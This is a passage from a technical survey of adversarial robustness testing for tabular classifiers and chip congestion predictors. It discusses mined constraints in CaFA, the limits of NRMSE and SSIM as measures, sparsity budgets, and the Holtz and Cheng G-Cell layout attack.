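Declared rules require an expert for each dataset. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts rules from the training data with a method from database research. It then perturbs a row and adjusts the result to satisfy those rules.

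Each mined rule is a denial constraint, a list of conditions that cannot all hold for the same pair of rows. For example, a rule for a bank's marketing records might forbid two clients from having the same number of earlier contacts but different results from the earlier campaign. To apply the rule to a single perturbed row, CaFA compares that row with a fixed training row. If the training row is a client with no earlier contacts and the result "unknown", the rule becomes "a client with no earlier contacts must have the result 'unknown'". The rule for pairs has exceptions, since two clients contacted once may have responded differently. The mining program, FastADC, therefore accepts rules with a violation rate of up to 1%, which also keeps a few faulty records from eliminating a useful rule.

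This produces too many rules to enforce. CaFA takes the 10,000 shortest and ranks them by a score computed on a sample of 3,000 training rows. The score combines the rule's brevity, how far the data support it, the share of row pairs that break it, and the share of rows that belong to such a pair. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the weights of these four measures by inspecting the resulting rankings. They usually keep the best 5,000 rules and, for each rule, compare the perturbed row with one training row.

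CaFA measures the cost of a change in two ways. For numerical fields, it divides each change by the field's range and takes the largest result:

$$\max_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{R_i}$$

Here δᵢ is the change to field i, and Rᵢ is the field's range. Ben-Tov and colleagues set the limit at 1/30. If ages in a table span 60 years and balances span €30,000, the attack may change an age by up to 2 years and a balance by up to €1,000. The second measure of size is the number of changed fields. Switching categories affects only this count, so replacing "employed" with "unemployed" counts for no more than changing an age by one year.

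CaFA perturbs the data with a form of PGD that scales each field's change to that field's range, rounds whole-number fields and always selects exactly one category for each categorical field. After each successful run, CaFA freezes the field that contributed least and tries again with the others.

A solver then looks for values that satisfy the mined rules and stay within the size limit. It may change up to half of the fields, starting with those that the rules restrict least, and CaFA searches for the smallest number of fields that works. The solver doesn't use the model under attack, so its changes can stop the example from fooling that model. The table shows this for an ordinary neural network on three datasets.

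| Dataset and stage | Misclassified | Obeys the mined rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, before the solver | 94.0% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| Phishing, after | 63.5% | 93.3% | 58.5% |
| Bank marketing, before | 78.1% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Bank marketing, after | 44.7% | 66.4% | 27.3% |
| Personal income, before | 87.5% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| Personal income, after | 65.2% | 61.7% | 32.4% |

MOEVA, given the same rules, achieved both goals on 43.5%, 8.8% and 20.5% of rows, respectively. CaFA's successful rows differed from the clean ones in three or four fields on average.

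Freezing fields made rows more likely to obey the rules even before the solver ran. On the phishing data, freezing raised the share of rows that obeyed them from 19.4% to 49.6%, presumably because changing fewer fields breaks fewer of the links between them. These percentages don't measure whether such sparse changes also keep a row close to the data distribution.

Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test CaFA against CAPGD or CAA, and Djilani and colleagues left CaFA out of their study because FastADC could not handle the number of constraints in their datasets.

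### How far to trust mined rules

A useful set of mined rules accepts real records and rejects impossible ones. To test this on the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues first counted how many unseen real records passed every mined rule. They then took the records that passed, broke a hand-written rule in each, and counted how many the mined rules rejected.

| Constraints applied | Real records accepted | Deliberate violations caught |
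|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The set of 5,000 rules offers the best balance, but it misses a quarter of the violations and rejects about one real record in nine. Each rule has few exceptions, but they add up over thousands of rules. An attack's success rate also depends on the set. As Ben-Tov and colleagues enlarged it, CaFA's success on the bank data fell from about 78% to about 30% against the same model.

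The mined rules captured simple relationships, such as an address having no more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page, and these gaps mattered in practice. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit each page's address and code by hand to match the rows the attacks had produced. They managed this for up to about 55% of the pages while still evading the detector. One page needed an address one character longer with one digit fewer, and an email function hidden in code that never runs. Following the mined rules worked no better than only limiting the number of changed fields.

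Mined and hand-written rules can also treat a coincidence as a requirement. Of the four hand-written rules for the bank data, one requires every student to be single and no older than 35, and another requires every administrator's highest level of education to be secondary. Nearly all the records fit both rules, but a married 40-year-old student and an administrator with a degree are both possible. Declared rules can have the same fault. For the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues set each field's limits at the lowest and highest values in the training set, which excludes a genuine loan slightly larger than any in that set.

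A record can also satisfy every rule and still be very unusual. Suppose a client is 34, single, a manager with a degree, and has €60,000 in the account. The bank has never contacted this client, and the earlier result is "unknown". An attack changes "manager" to "student". The perturbed record passes all four hand-written rules because the student is single and under 36, the earlier result matches the lack of contact, and the rule for administrators does not apply. Only one field has changed, and its new value is ordinary.

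Suppose the training data contain 10,000 clients, of whom 200 are students and 300 have more than €50,000. If occupation and balance were unrelated, about six clients would be students with that much money (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03). Students tend to have less money, so the data may include only one. The model has had almost no chance to learn about such clients, so an error on the perturbed record is weak evidence of how it performs on other clients.

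A mining program could add a rule that no student has more than €50,000, since one exception in 10,000 is well below the 1% tolerance. This would exclude the perturbed record, but also the one real client like it. Such a rule describes what is common rather than what is possible, so it is a crude check on the distribution. Adding enough rules to exclude every rare combination would also reject many ordinary records, as the set of 3.5 million rules did. Some attacks avoid rules and search within a learned model of the data.

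## What normalised error and structural similarity measure

A perturbed input can satisfy the design rules and the links between fields and still be far from the clean input. To compare data on a grid, such as wire maps or temperature fields, researchers often use two scores from signal and image processing. Normalised error (NRMSE, or NRMS in some papers) averages the element-by-element differences between two arrays. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the patterns in small patches of the two arrays. Each score reduces a pair of arrays to one number, so its meaning depends on which two arrays the tester compares.

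### Change in the input or damage to the prediction

A tester can compare the perturbed input with the clean input to measure how small the change is, and wants a low NRMSE and a high SSIM. These scores can also measure how much damage the attack did, by comparing the model's prediction with the correct answer. In that case, a successful attack produces a high NRMSE and a low SSIM.

Work on congestion normally makes the second comparison. *CircuitNet* (2022), a public dataset of chip layouts, reports an NRMSE of 0.040 and an SSIM of 0.80 for an existing congestion predictor. Both figures describe forecasts for layouts that nobody had attacked. Holtz and Cheng also score forecasts this way, but they limit changes to the layout separately, using G-Cell boundaries and a cap on the number of moved cells. A low SSIM in such a paper therefore doesn't mean the attack altered the layout heavily,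 and a threshold for a good forecast doesn't limit changes to the input.

### Normalised error and its range

For two arrays A and B with n elements each, the formula is

$$\mathrm{NRMSE}(A,B)=\frac{1}{R}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

The square root gives the typical difference in the original units, such as degrees, and dividing by R, a range of values, removes the units. *HGRP* (Sheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of congestion prediction, sets R to the highest minus the lowest value in the correct congestion map.

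The choice of R can change the NRMSE a great deal. Suppose an attack alters an oven's temperature profile by a root-mean-square difference of 2 °C. If the clean profile runs from 180 to 200 °C and R is that profile's range, the NRMSE is 0.1. If R is the range of the whole training set, and that set runs from 20 to 420 °C, the same change gives 0.005. A range taken from a single array also depends on that array's extreme values, and if the array is constant, R is zero and the NRMSE is undefined.

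The worst choice for a test is a range that the attack can enlarge. Suppose the tester takes R from the clean and perturbed profiles together, and the attack changes one of 100 readings. R is then at least as large as the change, so the NRMSE cannot exceed 1/√100, or 0.1, however extreme the new reading is. Fixing the range before the attack avoids this.

Some studies transform the values before computing errors. *VeriHGN* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each congestion value x with log(1 + x), then divides by the largest transformed value in the dataset. On this scale, predicting 1 when the correct value is 3 gives the same error as predicting 0 when it is 1. These errors are therefore not comparable with an NRMSE computed on the raw values.

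NRMSE averages over all elements, so it doesn't show how a change is distributed. An NRMSE of 0.01 can mean that every element moved by 1% of the range, or that one element in 10,000 moved by the full range.

### Structural similarity

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM to predict how good a distorted photograph looks to a person who could compare it with the original. They reasoned that people mainly notice changes to the structure of a scene, and much less a general change in brightness or contrast. The score compares the two images one small window at a time. For windows a and b at the same position, the usual form is

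$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}$$

Here μ is the mean of the values in a window, σ² is their variance, and σ_ab is the covariance of the two windows, which is positive if their values tend to be high and low in the same places. The first fraction compares average brightness. The second compares contrast and pattern, and is negative when one window is bright where the other is dark.

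The constants prevent division by zero. Wang and colleagues set C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible values, 255 for an ordinary greyscale image and 1 for a map of zeros and ones. The window is 11 by 11 pixels, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels gives more weight to pixels near its centre. The window moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score is the average over all positions. This score equals 1 only if the images are identical.

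Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways, all with the same mean squared error. The version with a uniform change in brightness had an SSIM of 0.99, the blurred version 0.71 and a heavily compressed version 0.69, which fits how distorted each one looks. On 344 compressed photographs that people had rated, SSIM predicted the ratings better than the other measures the researchers tested.

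An engineer may not want the same tolerance. The brightness change in the boat picture was about 14 grey levels, or 5.7% of the scale. On a temperature field scaled from 0 to 500 °C, the same change would be an offset of 28 °C, and SSIM could still be close to 0.99.

SSIM is also less independent of squared error than its name suggests. *Understanding SSIM* reviews earlier proofs of a close mathematical link between the two. If the two windows have the same mean, the first fraction is 1 and the formula rearranges to

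$$1-\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{\text{mean squared difference in the window}}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}$$

SSIM therefore divides the squared difference by how much the values vary locally, so a given difference lowers the score a little in a busy region and a lot in a flat one. Reporting both SSIM and normalised error still adds information, but they are not independent checks on the size of a change.

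### A short circuit and a shifted design

A simple wire map shows how poorly either score can reflect what matters to a circuit. The map has 256 by 256 pixels, with 1 for metal and 0 for empty space. It contains 128 vertical wires, each one pixel wide, separated by one-pixel gaps. The range of pixel values is 1, so NRMSE equals the root-mean-square difference.

| Change to the map | NRMSE | SSIM | Effect on the circuit |
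|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel in a gap becomes metal | 0.004 | 0.99997 | Two wires join and cause a short circuit |
| The whole design moves sideways by one pixel | 1 | −0.996 | None |

In the first row, one of 65,536 pixels differs by 1, so the NRMSE is √(1/65,536) = 1/256, or about 0.004. The altered pixel lies in at most 121 of the 60,516 windows, and even the window centred on it scores 0.86, so the average over the map barely changes. Although the chip no longer works, the perturbation is extremely small by either score.

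In the second row, every wire moves into a former gap, so all the pixels change and the NRMSE is 1. Both windows have a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25, so the second fraction of the SSIM formula is (−0.5 + 0.0009) / (0.5 + 0.0009), or −0.996. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives the same value for a checkerboard of single pixels and its inverse, which most viewers could hardly tell apart. If the cells and their terminals move with the wires, only the design's position changes, and only slightly.

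A variant called CW-SSIM tolerates small shifts and rotations, so it might give the moved design a fairer score. It would not help with the short circuit, where the score is already too high. A tool that traces electrical connections would detect the short immediately and would not flag the shift. Wire maps have to pass this kind of check before either score is used, and neither score can replace it.

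### Nearly empty regions

Layout and congestion maps often contain large, nearly flat regions. Wang and colleagues found that an earlier version of SSIM, which had no constants, was unstable in such regions because its denominators were close to zero. Adding constants fixed the instability, but those constants largely determine the score in flat regions.

Between the wires of the striped map, the two variances add up to about 0.5. In an empty area they are close to zero, which leaves only C₂ = 0.0009 in the denominator. The same squared difference can therefore count over 500 times as much in the empty area. If the attack puts its single metal pixel there instead of between two wires, the window centred on it scores 0.0003 rather than 0.86. An isolated speck of metal may break a design rule, but it connects nothing. SSIM is therefore far lower for the electrically harmless pixel than for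 the one that causes a short circuit.

The first fraction has a similar problem near zero. *Understanding SSIM* compares pairs of plain images two grey levels apart. People can hardly see the difference in either pair, but the score is almost 1 for white and nearly white, and only about 0.62 for black and nearly black. On a congestion map with values from 0 to 1, if the correct value across a region is 0, a forecast of 0.02 scores only 0.2, while a forecast of exactly 0 scores 1.

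SSIM is a poor guide to whether a forecast has found the hotspots, because every window that is empty in both maps scores 1 and raises the average. Suppose a map of 256 by 256 G-Cells has congestion of 1 in a single block of 10 by 10 and 0 everywhere else. A forecast of no congestion misses the entire block, yet its NRMSE is √(100/65,536), or 0.039, about the same as the 0.040 in *CircuitNet*. Its SSIM is above 0.99, because at most 400 of the 60,516 windows touch the block. By either measure, an attack that hid this hotspot completely would seem to have done no harm.

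Published results show a milder form of the same problem. Sheng and colleagues trained five versions of their network with different sizes and depths. NRMSE stayed between 0.0336 and 0.0338 and SSIM between 0.806 and 0.810, but the F1 score for hotspots ranged from 0.44 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of predicted hotspots that are real with the share of real hotspots that the model finds. It depends on the chosen cut-off between a hotspot and an ordinary G-Cell, but a measure that covers all cut-offs varied about as much.

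Hu and colleagues found that an almost constant forecast can have a low squared error because most of a congestion map is near zero. They therefore used rank correlation, which measures how well the model orders locations from least to most congested, to decide when to stop training. On layouts for a 14-nanometre process, a rival model had a lower root-mean-square error than theirs at the level of individual cells (0.033 against 0.043) but a much lower rank correlation (0.34 against 0.51). A tester who wants to know whether an attack hid congestion should report a hotspot or ranking measure as well as NRMSE and SSIM.

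### Data that are not pictures

SSIM also has problems with sensor readings and simulation outputs. In *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022) examined it as a way to check whether compression had damaged the output of a climate model. The usual method is to draw the original and compressed data as coloured maps and compare the pictures. When they replaced every value in a map of surface temperatures with the overall mean, the picture still scored 0.90.

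Choices unrelated to the data also affected the score. For rainfall before and after mild compression, the score was 0.992 with the standard settings and 0.884 with a different colour scheme. Keeping the standard colours but shrinking the factor 0.03 in C₂ almost to zero gave 0.754. Wang and colleagues had found their results fairly insensitive to the constants, but they had tested photographs, whereas rainfall rates span many orders of magnitude and most are tiny compared with the maximum.

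Applying the formula directly to the numbers instead of to pictures doesn't solve this. The constants depend on the full range of the data, so they can outweigh small values and push the score towards 1 even when two datasets are quite different. Baker and colleagues therefore rescale both datasets to run from 0 to 1, reduce both constants to 10⁻⁸ and round the values to 256 levels. They also handle missing values separately, so that one gap doesn't invalidate every window that contains it. With these changes, the constant temperature map scores 0.0002 instead of 0.90.

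When data include negative values, the original formula can score a window as nearly identical to a copy with every sign reversed. Wang and colleagues assumed that all values were zero or above, as they are in a photograph, but machine-learning pipelines often subtract the mean from each feature, which makes about half the values negative. If an attack then reverses the sign of every value in a window, the means have opposite signs and the covariance is negative. Unless the window's mean or variance is close to zero, both fractions in the formula are close to −1, so their product, the score, is close to +1.

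SSIM is unsuitable for tables because it assumes that neighbouring elements are related. The order of a table's columns is arbitrary, and rearranging them would change the score. NRMSE does not depend on the order, but with a single R for the whole row, changes to a field in euros can outweigh changes to one in years. Dividing each field's change by that field's own range, as CaFA does, avoids this problem.

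### Why a score for a pair says nothing about the distribution

NRMSE and SSIM depend only on the two arrays being compared, so neither can show whether an input is within a predictor's training distribution. Suppose one predictor was trained on layouts full of narrow parallel wires and another on layouts with only wide wires. The shifted stripes resemble the first predictor's training data but not the second's, yet their SSIM with the clean map is −0.996 in both cases.

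A high score doesn't guarantee that a layout is within the training distribution either. If the training layouts all came from finished, working designs, none of them contains a short circuit, so the map with one extra pixel is unlike any of them despite its SSIM of 0.99997.

A small change to a typical input can reasonably be expected to leave it typical when real inputs vary by at least that much in the same way, for example when the change looks like the sensor's own noise. The tester has to learn from the data how real inputs vary. A simple way to start is to compute the NRMSE between pairs of real inputs that should be nearly alike, such as two recordings of one machine at the same settings. If the attack's NRMSE is well below that of these pairs, the size of the change is ordinary. Its shape may still be strange, because an attack can put the whole change into one reading, while noise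 spreads over all of them.

### Using and reporting the scores

The scores are still useful for comparing attacks on the same data with the same settings. NRMSE is easier to interpret because multiplying it by R gives the typical change in physical units. SSIM can add information when position matters, such as when a forecast has the right amount of congestion in the wrong place. Its individual window scores also form a map of where two arrays differ.

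The name "SSIM" is used for different calculations. *Noise-Robust One-Bit Diffraction Tomography and Optimal Dose Fractionation* (2023), a paper on reconstructing images of an object's interior, drops the first fraction and sets C₂ to zero, but keeps the name. With that formula, a temperature field with 50 °C added to every reading gets a perfect score of 1 when compared with the original. Even programs that follow the usual formula can give different scores, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares common implementations with different design choices. According to Baker and colleagues, users have to change two settings in scikit-image, a widely used Python library, to match the 2004 version.

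The original SSIM program leaves out windows centred within five pixels of the border. A pixel in the corner of the map therefore belongs to only one window, where its weight is about one in a million, so an attack could change it with practically no effect on SSIM.

Wang and colleagues suggest weighting some regions more than others when the application requires it. For a layout or congestion map, a tester can report the lowest window score next to the average, or score the congested regions separately. A tester using SSIM on sensor data can reduce the constants step by step until the result stops changing, which is how Baker and colleagues chose theirs.

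For the short circuit, a complete entry would state that the scores compare the clean and perturbed wire maps. It would give an NRMSE of 0.004 with a fixed range of 0 to 1, and an average SSIM of 0.99997 with a lowest window score of 0.86. It would list the SSIM settings: an 11 by 11 Gaussian window, L = 1, the standard constants, and no windows centred within five pixels of the border. It would also include the largest change to any single pixel, which is 1 here, because a reader cannot tell from either average that the attack turned empty space into solid metal.

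## Limiting how many elements may change

A sparsity budget limits how many elements of the input an attack may alter. This count is the ℓ0 norm, ‖δ‖₀, where δ is the perturbed input minus the clean one. If three of the 1,000 entries in δ are nonzero, ‖δ‖₀ is 3, however large those entries are. The budget lets a tester directly control how widely a change is spread, which NRMSE does not measure.

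Limiting the number of changed elements suits inputs made of separate objects. Moving every cell on a chip by one nanometre would take every cell off its permitted site. If an attack moves only 1% of the cells, the rest stay where the placement tool put them, and an engineer can list and inspect the ones that moved. A count also suits sensor data, because sensors often fail one at a time and an intruder who controls one sensor may be unable to alter the others. The heat-exchanger test discussed later allows changes to only one sensor. *Sparse-PGD*, by Zhong and Liu, gives similar examples for cameras, such as stickers on road signs. A count needs no common unit, so a tester can apply it to a mix of temperatures and pressures without deciding how many degrees equal one bar.

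Limiting how many elements may change does not limit how much each one changes. With a budget of one, an attack could raise a temperature from 20 to 10,000 °C or move a cell to the opposite corner of the chip. Once an element counts as changed, changing it further uses no more of the budget, so an attack will often change it as much as possible. Testers therefore also give each element its own permitted range.

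### The two limits in the congestion attack

Holtz and Cheng combine both limits in their attack on congestion predictors. They call the cap on the number of moved cells "global imperceptibility" and set it at 1% or 5%. They call the rule that each cell must stay in its own G-Cell "local imperceptibility". For the horizontal positions x of the cells, the feasible set is

$$S(x)=\{\,z:\ \lVert z-x\rVert_0\le k,\quad l_i\le z_i\le u_i\ \text{for every cell } i\,\}$$

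Here k is the largest number of cells that may move, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the left and right edges of cell i's G-Cell.

The layouts come from the CircuitNet dataset, and CircuitNet's *Basic Properties* gives their dimensions. A G-Cell is a square with sides of 2.25 micrometres, and a layout is about 450 micrometres across. A cell can therefore move by up to 0.5% of the layout's width in each direction. The abstract of the attack paper mentions shifts of "0.001% of the layout space", which sounds much smaller. That figure probably refers to area, because CircuitNet divides a layout into about 300 by 300 G-Cells and one of 90,000 is roughly 0.001%. (The stated dimensions would give only 200 by 200.)

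Even a 1% budget lets the attack move hundreds of cells, because the six designs in the dataset have between 20,350 and 61,677 cells each. The limit is 203 cells for the smallest design and 616 for the largest. At 5%, it rises to as many as 3,083.

### Projecting onto a sparse feasible set

A gradient step moves nearly every cell and pushes many out of their G-Cells. The projection then has to find the layout z in the feasible set that is nearest to the resulting positions y. It does this by minimising the sum of (yᵢ − zᵢ)² over all cells.

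If cell i does not move, it goes back to its clean position xᵢ and adds (yᵢ − xᵢ)² to the sum. If it does move, its best position is the point in its G-Cell nearest to yᵢ, which is yᵢ itself or the edge that yᵢ has crossed:

$$z_i^*=\max\{l_i,\ \min\{y_i,\ u_i\}\}$$

This adds (yᵢ − zᵢ*)² to the sum. Letting cell i move therefore saves

$$\phi_i=(y_i-x_i)^2-(y_i-z_i^*)^2$$

Holtz and Cheng call this reduction the gain. It is never negative, because xᵢ also lies in the G-Cell, so zᵢ* is at least as close to yᵢ as xᵢ is. Moving one cell does not change another cell's gain, so the sum is smallest when the k cells with the largest gains move and the others return to their original positions.

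This example has five cells in a row of G-Cells that are 2 micrometres wide, with k = 2. All positions are in micrometres.

| Cell | Clean position x | G-Cell | After the gradient step y | Clipped z* | Gain | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.8 | 2 to 4 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.00 − 3.24 = 0.76 | 3.8 |
| C | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.44 − 0 = 1.44 | 5.4 |
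| D | 7.0 | 6 to 8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 1.44 − 0.04 = 1.40 | 6.0 |
| E | 9.9 | 8 to 10 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 | 9.9 |

Cells C and D have the largest gains, so they move and the others return to their clean positions. The gradient step moved B furthest, but B starts only 0.2 micrometres from the edge of its G-Cell, so clipping removes most of that movement. The squared distances add up to 5.10 when C and D move, compared with 5.74 if B and C moved instead.

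The published derivation covers one coordinate at a time. A program that applied it separately to horizontal and vertical positions might choose different cells for each direction, and so could move up to 2% of the cells on a 1% budget. To count cells correctly, a tester can add each cell's two gains and rank the sums.

### The predictors and the test

Holtz and Cheng attacked two predictors. One is the convolutional network from *Global Placement with Deep Learning-Enabled Explicit Routability Optimization* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021). The other is a single-layer graph network, which passes information between connected elements of the circuit. The convolutional network receives three maps that software computes from the placement, not the cell positions themselves. One map marks the areas covered by macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. The other two estimate the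 density of wires and of pins, the terminals where wires connect to cells.

The correct answer is a map of congestion after global routing. Sheng and colleagues report that CircuitNet defines the congestion of each G-Cell as the demand for wires beyond its capacity, divided by that capacity. A G-Cell with room for 10 wires has a congestion of 0.3 if the demand is 13 wires and 0 if the demand is 8.

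Holtz and Cheng trained on 70% of the dataset's 10,242 layouts and attacked all of the remaining layouts, about 3,000. For each one, they ran PGD from five random starting points, with 100 steps each. The step size shrank from two G-Cell widths to a tenth of a width, and each update carried over part of the previous movement. The supervised attack increases the error against the correct congestion map, while the congestion-free attack lowers the mean squared value of the predicted map.

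Liu, Sun and colleagues had added that same mean squared value to the quantity that a placement program, DREAMPlace, tries to minimise, so that the program would move cells to reduce the predicted congestion. The attack lowers the prediction with moves that should leave the real congestion unchanged. A placement program guided by a predictor could therefore find such moves without any attacker.

The results of the placement study do not rule out this concern. Adding the predictor reduced the real congestion rate by 9.05% on average, so many of its suggestions were sound. But the sum of horizontal and vertical congestion rose in 9 of the 18 designs, mostly by a little, though in one it rose from 0.103 to 0.192. Prediction errors may have contributed, but the program was also optimizing for short wires, and the study did not separate the two causes.

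### How much the predictions changed

The table gives the average NRMSE and then the average SSIM between the predicted and correct congestion maps. Lower NRMSE and higher SSIM are better. Adversarial training means the predictor also learned from perturbed layouts.

| Test layouts | Convolutional, ordinary training | Convolutional, adversarial training | Graph, ordinary training | Graph, adversarial training |
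|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0393 / 0.8044 | 0.0393 / 0.7970 | 0.0348 / 0.8130 | 0.0393 / 0.7970 |
| 1% of cells moved at random | 0.0420 / 0.7970 | 0.0420 / 0.7123 | 0.0384 / 0.7974 | 0.0417 / 0.6933 |
| Congestion-free attack, 1% | 0.0791 / 0.6255 | 0.0561 / 0.6831 | 0.0743 / 0.6129 | 0.0403 / 0.7643 |
| Congestion-free attack, 5% | 0.0945 / 0.5152 | 0.0533 / 0.6181 | 0.0892 / 0.5032 | 0.0407 / 0.7392 |
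| Supervised attack, 1% | 0.1055 / 0.4534 | 0.0431 / 0.7011 | 0.1744 / 0.4461 | 0.0411 / 0.694 |
| Supervised attack, 5% | 0.1467 / 0.4334 | 0.0440 / 0.7193 | 0.1835 / 0.4219 | 0.0417 / 0.695 |

When the supervised attack moved 1% of the cells, the ordinary convolutional network's SSIM fell from 0.8044 to 0.4534 and its NRMSE rose from 0.0393 to 0.1055. Randomly moving the same number of cells reduced SSIM only to 0.7970.

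Raising the budget to 5% lowered SSIM by only another 0.02, although NRMSE continued to rise. Most of the loss in SSIM had already happened at 1%, so a much smaller budget might do serious damage. Starting tests well below 1% and plotting the damage against the budget would help show how many cells an attack needs to change.

The supervised attack made the network predict congestion in the wrong places but barely changed the overall amount it predicted. The mean squared value of the predicted map was 0.010 before the attack and 0.011 after it, so an engineer who monitored only this overall score would not notice the errors. Holtz and Cheng report false hotspots in empty regions and missed hotspots in highly congested regions, such as those with macros.

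The congestion-free attack does lower that score, to 0.0012 with 1% of the cells and only slightly further, to 0.0011, with 5%. The abstract calls this a decrease of up to 90% in predicted congestion. Because the score averages squared values, the typical predicted value fell by less, about 65%, from about 0.10 to 0.035. That is a serious error, but the map still shows some congestion.

### Whether the predictions became unacceptable

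Holtz and Cheng count predictions as good if their NRMSE is below 0.2 and their SSIM is above 0.8, and conclude that the attacked predictor fails this standard. They cite Liu, Sun and colleagues, who took the standard from a paper on FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture. Neither study shows that a forecast stops being useful to a designer at an SSIM of 0.8.

On average, the attacked predictors fail only the SSIM requirement. Even the worst NRMSE in the table, 0.1835, is below the 0.2 limit. On clean layouts, the convolutional network passes the SSIM requirement by just 0.0044, and random movement is enough to make it fail. Holtz and Cheng report that almost all attacked layouts scored below 0.8, but with a clean average of 0.8044, many probably scored below 0.8 before the attack. The drop from 0.80 to 0.45 is much better evidence of damage than crossing the threshold.

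### What adversarial training changed

For adversarial training, Holtz and Cheng used their attack to perturb half of the layouts in each batch. Against the supervised attack at 1%, the convolutional network's SSIM rose from 0.4534 to 0.7011, and its NRMSE fell from 0.1055 to 0.0431, close to the clean value. The graph network's SSIM improved by a similar amount, and its NRMSE improved by more.

Adversarial training lowers SSIM under random movement, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. The convolutional network's score fell from 0.7970 with ordinary training to 0.7123 with adversarial training, and the graph network's fell from 0.7974 to 0.6933. A design team that worries more about ordinary variation than about worst cases might prefer the ordinary predictor, at least by this measure. Any loss on clean layouts is harder to judge, because the two adversarially trained networks have exactly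 the same clean scores, 0.0393 and 0.7970, despite their different designs. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The attack also appears not to have found the worst case for the defended convolutional network. The congestion-free attack is meant to lower the mean squared prediction, which was 0.010 on clean layouts. Instead, it rose to 0.011 when up to 1% of the cells could change and to 0.012 when up to 5% could. Leaving the layouts unchanged would have kept it at 0.010, and the 5% result should be no higher than the 1% result because any change allowed at 1% is also allowed at 5%. The defended network's results may therefore partly reflect an unsuccessful search, and a better attack could do more damage.

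### Stronger searches within the same budget

Zhong and Liu explain that plain projection tends to search poorly under a sparsity budget because the feasible set is not convex, so the point halfway between two permitted inputs may not be permitted. For example, with a budget of one cell, the attack may move cell A or cell B, but the halfway point moves both. PGD with a direct projection onto such a set, which they call PGD₀, often gets stuck with a poor choice of elements.

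The gain formula shows how this can happen with cells. Suppose every gradient step is two G-Cell widths long, the starting size in the congestion attack, and its direction depends only on the sign of the gradient. All cells then end up outside their G-Cells, and an unmoved cell's gain depends only on the distance d it can move before reaching the edge. With d measured in G-Cell widths, the gain is 4 − (2 − d)², which is at most 3. The projection would therefore select the cells with the most room to move, even if other cells had a greater effect on the prediction.

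The chosen cells then tend to stay chosen. If a chosen cell has moved 0.7 widths to the edge and the gradient still points the same way, its gain at the next step is (0.7 + 2)² − 2² = 3.29. An unmoved cell can gain at most 3, so it can't replace the chosen one. Steps scaled by the size of the gradient would take each cell's effect into account. Holtz and Cheng describe both kinds of step but don't say which they used in their experiments.

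Sparse-PGD avoids this by choosing which elements to change separately from how much to change them. It writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where p contains the sizes of the changes, m contains a 1 for each element that changes and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. A gradient cannot adjust zeros and ones directly, so the method keeps an adjustable score for every element and sets m to 1 for the k highest scores. If the attack fails and the selection stays the same for three consecutive steps, the method draws new random scores. One version also updates the sizes for unselected elements, so they are already adjusted if those elements are selected later.

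Zhong and Liu's Sparse-AutoAttack combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, a random search that needs only the model's outputs, and runs each for up to 10,000 steps. They also compare their method with several older ones. Like Sparse-PGD, SAIF separates the sizes of the changes from the choice of which elements to change, but it can still get stuck. SparseFool and GreedyFool produce sparse changes without strictly limiting how many elements change, and they become much weaker when a tester enforces the limit afterwards. A limit on the total size of the changes, the ℓ1 norm, is easier to handle mathematically but doesn't guarantee that few elements change.

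These methods come from work on image classifiers. A tester could apply Sparse-PGD to a layout by limiting each entry of p to the cell's G-Cell and using m to select whole cells. Zhong and Liu similarly count a pixel in a colour image once, even if all three of its colour values change. They also found that classifiers trained against PGD₀ were not very robust against stronger sparse attacks. The adversarially trained congestion predictors may have the same weakness, since they were trained against an attack that also relies on direct projection.

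No published study appears to have repeated the G-Cell attack on a newer congestion predictor, such as Lay-Net, in which Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combine layout and circuit connections, or the 2026 network by Sheng and colleagues. Their accuracy on clean layouts doesn't indicate how they would respond to the attack. In the 2024 study, the graph network was more accurate than the convolutional one on clean layouts, but its NRMSE rose further under the supervised attack. A repeat could also use newer layouts, since CircuitNet added a third dataset in May 2026, according to its *Change Log*.

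### What the G-Cell boundary guarantees

The guarantee that congestion stays the same depends on how a global router represents a chip. The router treats each G-Cell as a point on a grid and assigns a capacity to every link between neighbouring G-Cells. For each net, it looks for a path between the G-Cells that contain the net's pins. If every pin stays in its G-Cell, the routing problem stays the same, so the solution and the resulting congestion should not change.

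This argument is convincing for the simplified router that Holtz and Cheng describe, but they do not report running the actual routing tool again. A commercial router may account for details that the simplified one omits, so a tester could run the actual tool on a sample of perturbed layouts.

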